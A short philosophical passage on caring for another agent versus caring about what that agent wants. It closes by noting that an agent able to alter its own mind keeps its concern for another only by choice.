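The care must also extend to what B wants. A principal that wants to save B's soul, or to teach B to value wild rivers, may care deeply about B while opposing almost everything B wants. A principal that resents the other, and so gives negative weight to what the other wants, makes their aims conflict more than they otherwise would. If A can alter its own mind, its concern for B lasts only as long as A chooses to keep it.
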